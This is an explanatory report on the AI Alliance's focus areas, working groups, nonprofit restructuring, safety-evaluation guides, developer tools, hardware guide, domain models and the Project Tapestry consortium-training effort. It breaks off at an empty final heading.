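# The AI Alliance's focus areas and working groups

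## The six focus areas and how the work is organised

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies, universities, research institutes, government agencies and nonprofits that builds and promotes open-source artificial intelligence. IBM and Meta launched it on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations, including AMD, Intel, Hugging Face, CERN, NASA and Yale University. At the time, OpenAI, Google and Amazon kept their leading models closed, so outside developers could use them only on the companies' terms, whereas anyone can download, examine and adapt an open model. In the AI Alliance's *Open innovation in AI is essential*, the founders argued that openness widens access, builds trust, lets many more people test the technology and helps companies sell products. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, described the launch as an apparent attempt to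 challenge the perceived dominance of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Darío Gil, the head of IBM's research lab, told Weiss that talk about AI had centred on "a very small number of institutions". IBM and Meta had both already released open models, so promoting openness served their business interests as well as their principles.

### From objectives to focus areas

The AI Alliance set out six objectives in its launch announcement, but these were not yet its six focus areas. On the same day, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *IBM, Meta form AI Alliance with broad group of companies, universities* (2023) listed only four areas: responsible AI, open foundation models, diversified hardware, and skills, education and research. There were six by March 2024, when the AI Alliance (2024) presented its programme at a NASA workshop. By May, its *Focus areas* page described each one.

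| Objective, December 2023 | Closest focus area, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Develop benchmarks, evaluation standards and a catalogue of vetted safety tools | Trust and safety |
| Advance open foundation models, including multilingual, multimodal and scientific ones | Open foundation models and data |
| Foster a range of AI hardware through the software that supports it | Hardware enablement |
| Support AI skills and exploratory research | Skills and education |
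| Inform the public and policymakers about benefits, risks and regulation | Advocacy, with some of the work under skills and education |
| Encourage open development and hold events on uses of AI | Advocacy in part; the events and programmes went to open foundation models |
| No separate objective | Applications and tools |

Four objectives became focus areas with little change. The new area was for people who build models and applications. At launch, the Alliance had mentioned tools mainly for other purposes, such as safety testing or getting AI to run on more kinds of chip.

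The Alliance no longer listed public information and open development as separate objectives, and advocacy became the sixth focus area. Advocacy corresponds only loosely to those two objectives, because the Alliance kept educational material for policymakers under skills and education and wrote a new description for advocacy that dealt with regulation. Policy had been an early priority, since one of the Alliance's first two working groups, set up in February 2024, was for policy advocacy. The other was for safety and trust tooling.

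### What each area covers

Members working on trust and safety create benchmarks and testing methods to measure AI systems, and software that detects or reduces their risks. Applications and tools covers software for building AI systems, such as PyTorch, a library for training and running neural networks. It also covers ways to run large AI jobs on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines. Both areas produce software for developers, but they differ in purpose. For example, a library that helps a bank build a chatbot belongs to applications and tools, while a test of whether the chatbot leaks account details belongs to trust and safety.

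The Alliance later widened its testing work to cover particular uses and industries as well as harm, according to its *Trust and Safety* page. It also did not always keep to its own boundaries between focus areas. *Our members are building the future of AI*, the Alliance's list of projects labelled by focus area, puts the Open Agent Lab under trust and safety, although the lab mainly builds agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps.

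The hardware enablement area covers the software that lets AI models run on different accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that speed up AI computation), but not the design of the chips themselves. In its March 2024 slides, the AI Alliance named portability between Nvidia, AMD, Intel and IBM hardware as the goal, and researchers' attachment to CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, as one of the obstacles. The area's work includes making PyTorch models run well on particular accelerators and measuring the energy that large AI workloads consume, while general improvements to PyTorch belong to the applications and tools area.

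The open foundation models and data area covers large models trained on broad data, which others adapt to particular tasks. The Alliance was especially interested in models that work in several languages, handle several kinds of input or serve a particular scientific field. The launch objective did not mention datasets, but the March 2024 slides had "data" in the area's name, and a year later the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative* (2025) slides included datasets in the area's mission. The area overlaps with applications and tools, because the Alliance assigned open-source tools for training, tuning and running models to both.

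The skills and education focus area supports teaching, training and exploratory research, much of it with universities. The advocacy focus area urges governments to adopt rules under which open AI can grow. A course that explains AI to civil servants would fall under skills and education, while a submission asking them to change a draft rule would fall under advocacy.

### Working groups, projects and members

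Members do the work through projects. The AI Alliance defines a project as organised work with clear goals, governance and openly accessible results, which may be a dataset, a software stack or a policy position paper. This broad definition affects how many projects the Alliance counts.

The AI Alliance manages core projects directly, such as a guide to accelerator software that it assigned to its hardware working group. Affiliated projects belong to member organisations, and the Alliance lists or promotes them. In May 2024, for example, it publicised an AI prize for science from the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP), a founding member, as an affiliated project. Several examples in the March 2024 slides were also members' own work, including Meta's Purple Llama safety tools and a geospatial model from IBM and NASA. An affiliated project may therefore receive little from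 the Alliance beyond publicity.

The AI Alliance has since renamed the two kinds of project. In July 2025 it called them "managed" and "supported", and by March 2026 it called them "core" and "supported". The difference in ownership stayed the same. Members who bring in a supported project keep control of it and do not have to transfer their intellectual property.

In the AI Alliance's working groups, people from member organisations and individual volunteers meet to run projects within a focus area. Co-leads head each group. Meta and IBM, the two founding companies, supplied the co-leads of the *Trust & Safety*, *Hardware Enablement* and *Skills & Education* working groups. The *Trust & Safety* group met for half an hour every two weeks. Other members shared the lead only in the *Open Foundation Models and Data* group, which had one co-lead from IBM and others from ServiceNow and the industrial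 AI company Aitomatic. The founders therefore had a good deal of control over the direction of a coalition that presented itself as member-driven.

Any individual can sign up for an AI Alliance working group or contribute to the Alliance's code on GitHub, but only organisations can become members, and they need an invitation. According to the Alliance's *How does an organization apply for membership?*, an interested organisation sends an enquiry and discusses its intended contribution in an online meeting. If the meeting goes well, the Alliance invites a formal application and processes it in one to two weeks. The Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?* lists a commitment to open innovation, resources for significant projects (money, staff, software or computing power), a contribution to the coalition's diversity, and influence in the AI community.

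Members choose where to work and can move between focus areas as their priorities change. According to its page *How are member organizations expected to contribute to the Alliance?*, the AI Alliance generally expects members to participate actively in at least one focus area or project, or to support the wider community.

### Counting members and projects

In December 2024, at the end of its first year, the AI Alliance reported more than 140 member organisations in 23 countries and 12 major working groups. It counted 93 active core and affiliated projects, more than 1,200 working group collaborators and five published guides. More than 500 people had joined the groups on applications and models, more than 230 the safety group, and more than 150 the skills group. Another 150 or so took part in the Open Trusted Data Initiative, an effort to catalogue datasets with clear licences and origins.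 These are the Alliance's own figures, and it did not say how active someone had to be to count as a collaborator.

The Alliance also promised to increase the breadth of its "reach and impact" tenfold in 2025, without saying how it would measure either. Membership grew much less. It had passed 180 organisations by June 2025 (AI Alliance, 2025) and had reached 205 in 29 countries by mid-2026, according to Stony Brook University's invitation to an Alliance briefing, *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. The invitation also mentions "more than 30 open projects".

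The two figures probably count different things, so they don't show that the Alliance lost two thirds of its projects. The 93 included affiliated projects, which members owned and would often have run anyway, whereas the invitation does not define an open project. The Alliance also uses the word "project" broadly, so any total depends on what is counted. Its list of core projects included a reply to a US government consultation and a statement against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. A count of software and datasets would exclude both.

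Other tallies from 2026 differ again. The Alliance's GitHub account held 50 code repositories in March, including housekeeping items such as a glossary and a website template. In November its projects page listed 22 entries. The Alliance probably also dropped some projects, since it had already described its July 2025 list as a prioritised selection. It is impossible to tell from the published totals how much of the drop comes from such cuts and how much from a change in counting.

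### From six areas to three categories

The first sign of regrouping was a change of names on the Alliance's help page. The page kept six areas in the same order, but applications and tools became "AI agents, application patterns, and tools", and hardware enablement became "Broadening the AI hardware ecosystem". The June 2025 announcement named only four major focus areas, which were agents, safety and governance, open datasets and models, and evaluation and benchmarks. That list omitted hardware, education and advocacy, although the same announcement gave education and advocacy a place in the Alliance's new legal structure.

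A month later, the Alliance's GitHub site listed only one entry for the hardware work, the accelerator guide, under "Deployment and Scaling". Agents had a separate, long section with protocols, frameworks and sample applications.

The AI Alliance then arranged its projects page in four categories: the Open Agent Hub, Open Data and Models, Safety and Governance, and Education and Advocacy. It divided Education and Advocacy into the United States, Europe and Asia Pacific, with descriptions that dealt mostly with policy. By November 2026 a version of the page with only the first three categories was online. Both versions were available during 2026, and Stony Brook University (2026) still named education and advocacy as a project area when it joined in July.

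The three-category page lists the accelerator guide in the Open Agent Hub, among the tools for building agents. Education remains as one entry under Safety and Governance, a catalogue of resources on using AI in teaching and research. That category's description also mentions advocacy, but none of the page's 22 entries is an advocacy project. Trust and safety and open models each still have a recognisable place on the page. The Open Agent Hub, which succeeded applications and tools, has the most entries, with 11 of the 22.

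### The two nonprofit bodies

The Alliance stopped listing advocacy among its projects after giving it a separate organisation. Gil had said at the launch that the governance structure might lead to an external nonprofit. On 20 June 2025 the Alliance announced two nonprofits, a 501(c)(3) and a 501(c)(6), types named after the sections of the US tax code that govern them. A 501(c)(3) is a charitable, scientific or educational body, and donations to it are usually tax-deductible. A 501(c)(6) is a trade association that promotes the common interests of an industry. The Alliance calls the two organisations AI Alliance Community, Inc. and the AI Alliance Innovation Association, though it has used several variants of the second name.

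Under the 2025 plan, the Community would run a research and education lab and manage scientific and open-source projects, while the Association would handle advocacy and policy, technology development and industry standards. By November 2026, the AI Alliance described the split in more detail, assigning data, evaluation, safety research and education to the Community and agents, models, applications and advocacy to the Association. This divides the category Open Data and Models between the two bodies. It also conflicts with the Alliance's GitHub page, which lists models and agents among the Community's main concerns. Responsibility for education and advocacy is clear, but the division of technical projects looks unsettled.

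In July 2026 the AI Alliance also described the Association as a way to fund open-source projects, including Project Tapestry, an international effort to build open models jointly. The Community is free to join, but members must contribute time, staff or other resources. The AI Alliance has listed annual Association dues from $1,250 for a company with fewer than 100 employees to $75,000 for an invited anchor member, who also receives a seat on the programme steering committee. That committee oversees project strategy and had representatives from 20 member organisations in June 2025.

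Each body has its own board. In 2025 the Alliance said that the founding co-chairs of both were Anthony Annunziata of IBM and a representative of Meta, whom it did not name. On the Alliance's *Leadership* page in August 2026, Annunziata was chairman of the Community and the only board member listed for the Association. Neither board included anyone from Meta, although the Alliance still listed the company as a member.

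## Guides and tools for developers: safety, applications and hardware

Most of the projects the AI Alliance manages directly in these three areas are guides, sample applications or testing tools for software developers. At least one runs in production at another organisation, but several others never got far past an outline.

### The 2024 safety survey

*The State of Open Source AI Trust and Safety*, published by Spisak, Greco and colleagues at the end of 2024, reports a survey of Alliance members. The introduction mentions 100 members, but the analysis covers 110 responses. About half of the respondents worked for enterprises, although enterprises made up only 19% of the membership. The Alliance had a little over 140 members at the time, of which about 27 were enterprises, so some companies probably submitted more than one of the roughly 55 enterprise responses. Start-ups and academic institutions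 together made up 65% of the members but supplied a minority of the responses. Most respondents were in the United States.

On average, respondents rated the importance of safety to their applications at about 8 out of 10. Legal concerns were the main reason they gave it weight, ahead of regulation and customer satisfaction, and the EU's AI Act was the law they thought about most, wherever they worked. They mainly used AI for chatbots, coding assistants and summaries. Even in a coalition for open AI, OpenAI's closed GPT models were one of the two most popular families, along with Meta's open Llama models.

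Two thirds of respondents had not come across a use of AI that was too risky to deploy. Spisak and colleagues thought this contradicted many narratives, but people who mostly deploy chatbots and summarisers would rarely encounter the riskiest uses. When asked what was missing, respondents put better safety tests first because they did not trust existing benchmarks. They put automated red-teaming (software that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) and better guardrails, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, next.

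The survey is a reasonable guide to what people at member organisations wanted from the safety working group, but not to what developers in general think, because members had already chosen to join a coalition for open AI. The top request also matched a project the group had started in October 2024. Some respondents said the survey should have asked about autonomous agents and about testing for particular uses, and the Alliance later moved its own testing work towards both.

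### From a named risk to a test

The October 2024 project became the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative, which the Alliance announced at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. According to the AI Alliance's *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)*, the aim was to let developers with little experience find and run the tests they need. The plan consisted of a taxonomy, evaluators, leaderboards and a reference stack.

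A chat assistant for a clinic's patients might treat an emergency as a routine question. The taxonomy would name this risk in a common list, where the clinic's developer could find it under healthcare. IBM, Meta and the benchmarking body MLCommons already had their own lists of harms. The Alliance wanted to combine them and add other things that people test for, such as performance.

An evaluator, software that runs one test, would then send the assistant messages from patients in trouble and check its replies. A benchmark would combine this evaluator with others, such as one that checks for leaked medical records. Leaderboards would show how popular open models scored and let the developer download a ready-made set of tests. The reference stack would run those tests on the clinic's own system, before launch and during live conversations. The AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative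 Overview* (2025) named two open-source tools for running such tests, lm-evaluation-harness and Unitxt.

The Alliance later built a chatbot of this kind as part of a separate guide to testing. *The Healthcare ChatBot Example Application and Exercises* presents it as a worst case, because patients can type anything and a bad answer could harm them. The Alliance offers it for teaching only and forbids any real medical use.

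A language model may word the same answer differently each time, so a test can't just compare its reply with an expected sentence. The Alliance's developers therefore had the model label each patient's message as an emergency, a prescription refill or other, instead of replying freely. An ordinary program can check whether the label is right. In the AI Alliance's *AI Testing Lightning Talk*, one patient is "gasping for breath" after starting a new drug, and the chatbot replies with a fixed instruction to hang up and dial 911.

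The exercises start with a handful of messages that the developers wrote, some asking for refills and some not. A program sends each message to the model and checks the response. The developers expected worked examples in the model's instructions to improve the results, but the results were often the same.

Since a few handwritten messages can't cover everything patients might ask, a model next writes hundreds of questions with the correct label for each. A model then rates every pair from 1 to 5 and explains its rating. In one run it rated 472 pairs and gave 444 (94%) the top rating. Of the 28 lower ratings, 23 were in the emergency file, where the model judged some cases ambiguous and others not to be emergencies.

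The 94% is weak evidence of quality because the AI Alliance used the same model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, to write the pairs and to rate them. This kept the exercise simple, but a clinician's ratings would be stronger evidence. The ratings also apply only to the test questions, not to the chatbot. The clinic would still need to test its chatbot on the questions, count the emergencies it missed and decide how many misses it could accept.

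The exercises run on a developer's own computer, and the Alliance supplies sample results for four open models. The largest model slowed down laptops with 32 GB of memory, but the other three, with 3 billion parameters or fewer, ran acceptably. The part on fitting these tests into standard tools such as PyTest, which many Python programmers use, was still unwritten.

### What became of the initiative

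The initiative itself made much less progress. When it went online, the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations* (2024) described all four parts and promised links to code and leaderboards "as they become available". Fourteen months later, in December 2025, the project's code repository, the AI Alliance's *trust-safety-evals*, still had only "skeleton" documentation and a promise of code soon. The repository had 38 open issues that month, according to Good First Issue's *trust-safety-evals*, a listing for prospective open-source contributors.

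SafetyBAT, a related tool mentioned by Spisak and colleagues, did go online. It compares safety benchmarks to see how similarly they rate models. It can help a developer choose a benchmark, but it doesn't test the developer's own application.

By late 2026 the AI Alliance listed three successor projects but no leaderboard. *Evaluation Is for Everyone* is meant to help developers find and use existing tests. The *Evaluation Reference Stack*, now a separate project, collects tools for writing and running them. *Testing Generative AI Agent Applications*, the guide with the healthcare chatbot, is for company developers who know how to test ordinary software but not software that includes a language model.

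This guide has become the centre of the evaluation work. According to the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects*, the current focus is on teaching developers to write "unit benchmarks". Like a unit test, a unit benchmark checks one small part of a program, such as whether the chatbot recognises refill requests. But a unit test either passes or fails, while a unit benchmark uses many examples and produces a score. The developer has to decide what score is good enough. Other chapters cover using one model to judge another, checking a model's output with conventional software, and the statistics needed to interpret the results.

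The change of plan looks sensible because a common taxonomy would have needed MLCommons, IBM, Meta and others to accept it, whereas developers can use the guide without that agreement. The guide is still unfinished, with many gaps that the AI Alliance has marked "TODO". The guide's GitHub repository was active in March 2026 but had only six stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like.

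### The safety user guide and the ranking project

The safety working group also writes the AI Trust and Safety User Guide, an introduction for people starting an AI project. The AI Alliance first presented it as a "living guide", which it publishes early and intends to keep revising. The Alliance argues that a company that ignores safety may disrupt its own operations, harm its users or run into new regulation. In the guide, experts from several organisations explain the main concepts and recommend ways to meet an application's needs.

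Anyone may reuse the guide if they credit it. In December 2025, Good First Issue listed its repository, *trust-safety-user-guide*, with 14 stars and a latest change on 1 December. The evaluations repository also last changed that day, so the change may have been routine maintenance across the Alliance's websites rather than new advice.

Another safety project aimed to rank safety priorities in finance, healthcare, education and law. Such a ranking was needed because a bank and a school face different risks and neither can test for everything. The project is not on the AI Alliance's late 2026 list, but the testing guide's healthcare example covers some of the same topics.

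### Sample applications and agent tools

AllyCat, the simplest of the application projects, is a chatbot that answers questions about a website. The Alliance built it partly to teach retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up relevant text and gives it to a language model along with the question. According to the AI Alliance's *AllyCat*, a crawler first downloads the site's pages, and other software strips out the web formatting and cuts the text into short passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and AllyCat stores these lists in a database. When a user asks a question, AllyCat finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question, and the language model uses those passages to write an answer.

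The whole AllyCat system can run on a laptop without any paid service. It had 78 GitHub stars in March 2026, more than Gofannon (62) or the deep research agent (49). IBM Developer's talk about it, *Chat with your website using an LLM*, listed 244 attendees. These numbers show interest but not how many websites use AllyCat. By June 2026 the developers had not published a packaged release on GitHub, so users had to install it from source code.

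Gofannon is for people who know a subject well but don't specialise in building agents. It began as a library of functions that agents could call, and the Alliance's developers later added a web application. According to the AI Alliance's *Gofannon*, a user picks tools and data sources in a guided interface, sets out the decisions the agent should make and watches it run. The user can then add a simple web page for others to try. Gofannon works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, so a prototype isn't tied to one supplier.

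PyPI (2025), the public index of Python packages, lists a new version of the function library nearly every Monday from late March 2025, at about the same hour. A script probably published them, so the number of versions is a poor measure of the work behind them. As of April 2026, the latest version listed was from 17 November 2025. Work on the web application continued, however, with changes to the Alliance's repository in March 2026.

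Gofannon also has the best evidence of practical use. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many widely used open-source projects, has used it to run security audits since early 2026, according to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026). The audits check code against a published list of security requirements. A lighter model filters the material, a medium one inventories the code, and the strongest does the difficult analysis. The foundation's staff found that the models raised far fewer false alarms when they were also told how a project was designed and deployed.

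The Apache Software Foundation uses Gofannon to run a second system, which inspects the automated workflows that its projects use to build and publish software. This system scanned more than 2,500 repositories and found 22 critical problems. Apache is not an ordinary outside customer, because its team helps to develop Gofannon and keeps its own copy, which it was still changing in June 2026, but it does rely on the software for real security work. For its scans of 230 repositories in August 2026, Apache used Anthropic's scanning software instead of Gofannon. Its staff also ran the Gofannon audits and Anthropic's software over the same repositories, and the comparison helped them to tune the scans.

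The Alliance's own showcase was a smaller application for matching researchers with suitable grants. It combined Gofannon with AgentLabUI, a workbench for building agents, and a web interface from ATA Systems. The AI Alliance says this approach produces applications "in days rather than weeks". AgentLabUI no longer had its own entry on the late 2026 project list.

Dana is a framework for writing agents that combine a language model with outside tools and knowledge of a particular field. The AI Alliance's *Open Agent Hub* promises agents that "learn, adapt, and improve themselves in production". Dana is not a core project and apparently comes mainly from Aitomatic, which also helped lead the models and data group.

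The AI Alliance's deep research agent is a set of sample programs that split up a question, consult several sources and write a report on the findings. The set includes working examples for finance, medicine and searching scientific papers. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. With MCP, a developer can add a new data source without writing a separate connection for each model. The developers were still updating the programs in March 2026.

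### CUBE and the testing of agents

The Common Unified Benchmark Environment (CUBE) is meant to reduce the work of connecting agents to benchmarks, which grows as researchers create more benchmarks. Each benchmark usually needs its own environment, such as a mock online shop or a simulated computer, and its own way of giving tasks to the agent, so a team may have to write a separate connection for each one. Five teams with different agent software would then need 50 connections to use the same ten benchmarks. With a common standard, each benchmark and each agent system needs only one connection, for a total of 15.

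Lacoste introduced CUBE on the AI Alliance's website in April 2026 under the slogan of wrapping each benchmark once. CUBE consists of a standard, software for building and testing agents with it, and a public registry of compatible benchmarks. The two software parts are core projects. How much work CUBE saves developers depends on how many benchmark authors adopt the standard, because a common wrapper helps little if the important tests don't use it.

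### Guides to applying AI, and hackathons

The Living Guide to Applying AI collects practical advice from experts, including designs that have worked in real products. Another guide, the AI Alliance's *MCP in the Enterprise*, is meant to help companies install, manage and secure MCP. In March 2026, its home page still had a "TODO" note in place of its description of MCP and a sample footnote left over from the website template. The late 2026 project list nevertheless describes it as a living guide "written by practitioners", so a guide on that list may not be finished.

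The Alliance has also lent its name to at least one hackathon, AI Agents Hack with AI Alliance, which closed in January 2026. Its event page lists 19 participants, six teams and one submission. One event is too little evidence to judge whether hackathons bring developers to the Alliance's tools.

### Why software gets tied to one maker's chips

Running a neural network takes a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. A framework such as PyTorch passes each operation to a kernel, a small program for a particular kind of chip. Many kernels use Nvidia's CUDA and don't run directly on AMD or Intel chips. An AMD tool translates much CUDA code into HIP, AMD's equivalent, but some CUDA features have no counterpart in HIP.

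A model may still run slowly after translation, because programmers tune a kernel to one chip's memory and special circuits, such as the tensor cores that speed up multiplication on Nvidia's GPUs. A translated kernel can give correct answers on another chip but leave much of that chip's power unused. CUDA also has many ready-made libraries, and Nvidia keeps old CUDA code working on new GPUs, so developers have good reasons to stay with it.

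A compiler can remove some of this dependence. PyTorch normally runs each operation immediately, using existing kernels. It can also gather the operations into a graph first, which lets a compiler combine them and generate code for either Nvidia or AMD chips. But *Unlocking AI Potential*, by Edelsohn, Richards and Wong, points out that many people still use the normal mode, which depends more heavily on GPUs and their libraries.

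Their text is the main part of the AI Alliance's *AI Accelerator Software Ecosystem Guide* (2024), which the hardware working group published as version 1.0.0 in September 2024. It catalogues the layers of software between a model and a chip:

| Layer | What it does | Examples in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Lets developers build and train models | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX, PaddlePaddle |
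| Compiler | Turns a model's operations into code for a chip | XLA, IREE, TVM |
| Kernel language | Lets programmers write the operations themselves | CUDA, HIP, SYCL, OpenCL |
| Exchange format | Moves a model between frameworks | ONNX, NNEF |
| Mobile software | Runs models on phones and small devices | ExecuTorch, LiteRT, Paddle Lite |

The guide is a useful overview of a confusing field, but not a neutral or careful buyer's guide. Richards and Wong came from the UXL Foundation, which promotes open alternatives to CUDA, and Wong also represented Khronos, the body behind SYCL and OpenCL. The acknowledgements include AMD, Intel, Meta and the software company Modular, but not Nvidia. The guide does concede that CUDA and AMD's software often perform better than OpenCL on common AI tasks without extra tuning.

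There are also errors an editor should have caught. The text describes ONNX as covering a wider range of models than NNEF, but the table that follows gives NNEF the wider scope. In another table the row labels are misaligned, so the compilation row lists types of chip. Many of the comparisons use words such as "high" and "growing", so a developer can't tell how much speed a particular model would lose on another chip.

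In June 2024 the AI Alliance said that its hardware group would release benchmarks that could have answered that question, covering inference (running a trained model), fine-tuning (adapting one) and the energy use of large AI workloads. The late 2026 project list includes no such benchmarks. It does include CUBE and two tests for models that work with geographic data, but these measure agents and models, not the chips that run them.

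## Open models and datasets

The AI Alliance's members began this work with open models for single industries. In 2026 the Alliance started a much larger effort to train a leading general-purpose model jointly across several countries.

### Models for chip factories and ships

SemiKong is a language model for semiconductor manufacturing, released in July 2024. Aitomatic built it with FPT Software and the chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron. The developers continued pretraining Meta's Llama 3, training it to predict the next word in texts about semiconductors, and then fine-tuned it on questions and answers. The first version focused on etching, the step that removes material from a wafer to leave the pattern of a circuit.

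*SemiKong* (Nguyen et al., 2024) reports that its model's answers scored higher than those of larger general-purpose models on qualities such as clarity, practical usefulness and logical flow. These scores measure how good an answer looks to a specialist, but not whether engineers who follow the advice produce fewer faulty wafers.

Aitomatic used nearly the same method for Llamarine, a ship navigation model it developed with Furuno, a Japanese maker of marine electronics. The training texts were maritime textbooks, research papers and Wikipedia articles. The 2025 *Llamarine* paper reported that the model outperformed general-purpose and commercial models at planning routes, judging risks and following maritime rules. But the developers wrote the benchmark, and newer models have since replaced the ones Llamarine beat, so the results don't show that Llamarine still has an advantage. An October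 2025 post listed on the AI Alliance's *Blogs* page presents the move from semiconductors to shipping as a "blueprint" for safety-critical industries.

### Molecules and satellite images

IBM and the Japanese materials company JSR started the Alliance's materials group. Its main models come from IBM and predict the properties of molecules, which could help chemists choose candidates to make and test. One model reads a molecule as a string of text and another reads it as a graph of atoms and bonds. Each format leaves out some information, so IBM designed the models to work together.

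The climate group has focused on models that interpret satellite images. Lacoste, who later introduced CUBE, led the development of GEO-Bench (2023), a set of six classification and six segmentation tasks. In classification, the model labels a whole image, for example by type of land cover, while in segmentation it labels every pixel, marking where a field ends and a forest begins.

GEO-Bench-2 (2025) has 19 datasets and adds tasks such as detecting objects and estimating quantities. It also groups the datasets by the ability they require. No model came first in every group. Models trained on ordinary photographs did well on high-resolution images, while models built for Earth observation did better on tasks that depend on light outside the visible range, as in farming and disaster response. A single overall score would not show this difference, which matters to someone choosing a model to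 map crops.

### Finding and preparing data

The AI Alliance cites a 2023 audit of 1,800 datasets by Longpre and colleagues, which found that the licensing of training data was concentrated and opaque. The Alliance responded with the Open Trusted Data Initiative. In its specification, the initiative asks contributors to state a dataset's licence, its provenance (where the data came from, who owns it and how it was processed) and whether it contains personal or sensitive information. Its catalog links to datasets hosted on other sites, mainly Hugging Face, the largest public host of open models and data. A declared licence is still only the uploader's claim. Someone could copy a million news articles and label them "open" without owning any of them, and an automated check that the licence field is filled in wouldn't detect this.

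Two tools from IBM Research help prepare data. Docling converts PDFs and office documents into structured text and is designed to preserve tables and reading order, which simpler converters often scramble. Data Prep Kit can then clean large collections by removing duplicates, identifying languages and filtering out personal information. It runs on a laptop or across a cluster.

The French company Pleias released SYNTH, a synthetic training corpus, with the Alliance in late 2025. Models generated the text from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles that Wikipedia's editors consider essential. Pleias trained small reasoning models on it from scratch. Synthetic text avoids some licensing problems, but it can't supply knowledge missing from the source articles. The Alliance's largest project is meant to gather that missing knowledge.

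### Project Tapestry

The Alliance launched Project Tapestry in April 2026, with Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and the chairman of AMI Labs, as chief science advisor. In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, LeCun complains that most of the world downloads open-weight models but almost nobody helps shape them. Tapestry's partners would train one base model together while keeping their own data, then adapt it into models they own.

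About 30 researchers and officials planned the work in Paris in May. The partners include Monash University, Stony Brook University, Aitomatic, BharatGen (India's publicly funded model programme) and Flower Labs, which makes software for distributed training. The Alliance's trade association raises money for the project.

The Alliance calls its method consortium training. *Consortium Training* (Wampler, 2026) introduces it through the example of federated learning on phones that learn to recognise their owners' faces. Millions of phones each improve a small model on their own photographs and send back only the changes. Tapestry would have dozens of participants instead of millions, each a national laboratory or similar institution with a large computing cluster and a large body of text.

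One round goes like this:

1. A central coordinator sends every partner the same base model.
2. Each partner trains the whole model on its own data for hundreds or thousands of steps.
3. The partner subtracts the old weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the new ones and sends back the difference, called a weight delta.
4. The coordinator reviews the deltas, merges the ones it accepts into the base and sends out the new version.

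Partners can also tune the base model on data they never share in any form. The Alliance calls the resulting models "sovereign derivatives", and each belongs to the partner that made it.

Here is an example of merging a single weight, with invented numbers. The weight starts at 0.50, and partner A has three times as much data as partner B.

| | Partner A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after local training | 0.62 | 0.54 |
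| Delta | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Influence by amount of data | 75% | 25% |
| Influence if no partner may exceed 60% | 60% | 40% |

If each partner's influence is proportional to its amount of data, the merged delta is 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.10, and the new weight is 0.60. With the cap, the merged delta is 0.088 and the new weight is 0.588. Both partners start the next round from that value. The coordinator repeats this calculation for every other weight in the model, and there may be billions.

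The cap is meant to stop a large partner from taking over. The AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, a prototype built around a tiny model, has such a cap and rejects low-quality deltas. Christopher Nguyễn of Aitomatic calls the aim "anti-capture". According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, he wants the architecture to guarantee that partners can't have things "yanked from" them when somebody's business strategy changes. However, if one partner's data are better than the others', the cap makes the shared model worse than it could have been.

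Workshop participants also discussed rolling back individual deltas. Hector Liu of MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, pointed out that a government might want to remove the influence of a particular body of text. This is harder for a model than for ordinary software. Later training started from weights that already included the unwanted delta, so subtracting it leaves its indirect effects in place.

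### Keeping data at home

Sending weights instead of data doesn't guarantee that the data stays secret. Researchers have reconstructed training examples from gradients, the adjustments a model computes at each training step. In its comparison of training methods, the AI Alliance (2026) argues that deltas are less risky because hundreds or thousands of steps dilute the trace of any one example. That is plausible, but a model can still memorise a passage and repeat it, and at an Alliance event in June Wampler called this one of the hard problems. No formal privacy is claimed for the prototype. A hospital network would probably want a mathematical limit on what its deltas can reveal before it took part, and such limits usually reduce accuracy somewhat.

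Tapestry lets partners share data on different terms. Some data may be fully open. The consortium may train on other data but not redistribute it, or may access it only through deltas. Some data stays entirely inside a partner's own derivative. Anyone who offers a dataset must describe its provenance, licence, personal data, quality, jurisdiction and permitted uses.

In a hypothetical entry, a port authority offers 20 years of shipping records. The entry would list the authority as owner and the country whose law applies. It would also include notes that crew names have been removed and that two years of records are incomplete. The permitted uses might include training and evaluation but exclude generating synthetic data from the records. The catalog would hold this description, while the records would stay on the port's computers.

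The Common Crawl Foundation, which collects an open archive of the web and took part in the Paris workshop, called responsible data management a big challenge for Tapestry. Its Pedro Ortiz Suarez has also shown that plenty of text on the open web remains to be found. About 40% of the open web is in English, and a pilot with the African research community Masakhane found more than 28 million new pages.

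### The first milestone

The partners completed Milestone Zero on 1 September 2026. Four sites trained and tuned shared models in two proofs of concept, exchanging weights but no training data. The Alliance lists the sites as BharatGen in India, Monash University in Australia, Sydney and Virginia.

Merging more often gave better results. When the partners halved the number of merges but kept total training the same, the result was about a third worse. This is a problem for Tapestry, whose design relies on infrequent merges because partners on different continents send their deltas over the public internet, which is far slower than the links inside a data centre. The Alliance builds on DiLoCo, a published method for training with few exchanges, and says that such methods have matched conventional training in research. The September result suggests that they may not do so when partners' data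 and machines differ as much as these partners' do.

The Indian site had more GPUs and a faster network than the Australian one, so it finished its data early, merged only a couple of updates from its partner, and learned little from the Australian data. The coordinator could make the fast site wait, but then expensive chips would stand idle. It could also give the slow site less data, but then the model would learn less from that country's data. This matters more than an ordinary scheduling problem because Tapestry's smaller partners are supposed to gain the most from pooling.

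Disconnections caused less trouble. When one site dropped out, the other carried on with the latest update it had, and no site waited for another longer than a set limit.

The runs are decent evidence that institutions in different countries can operate the system. A prospective partner would also care how the shared model compares with one that a single partner could have trained alone on the same budget, but none of these findings includes that comparison.

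### Teaching a model a culture

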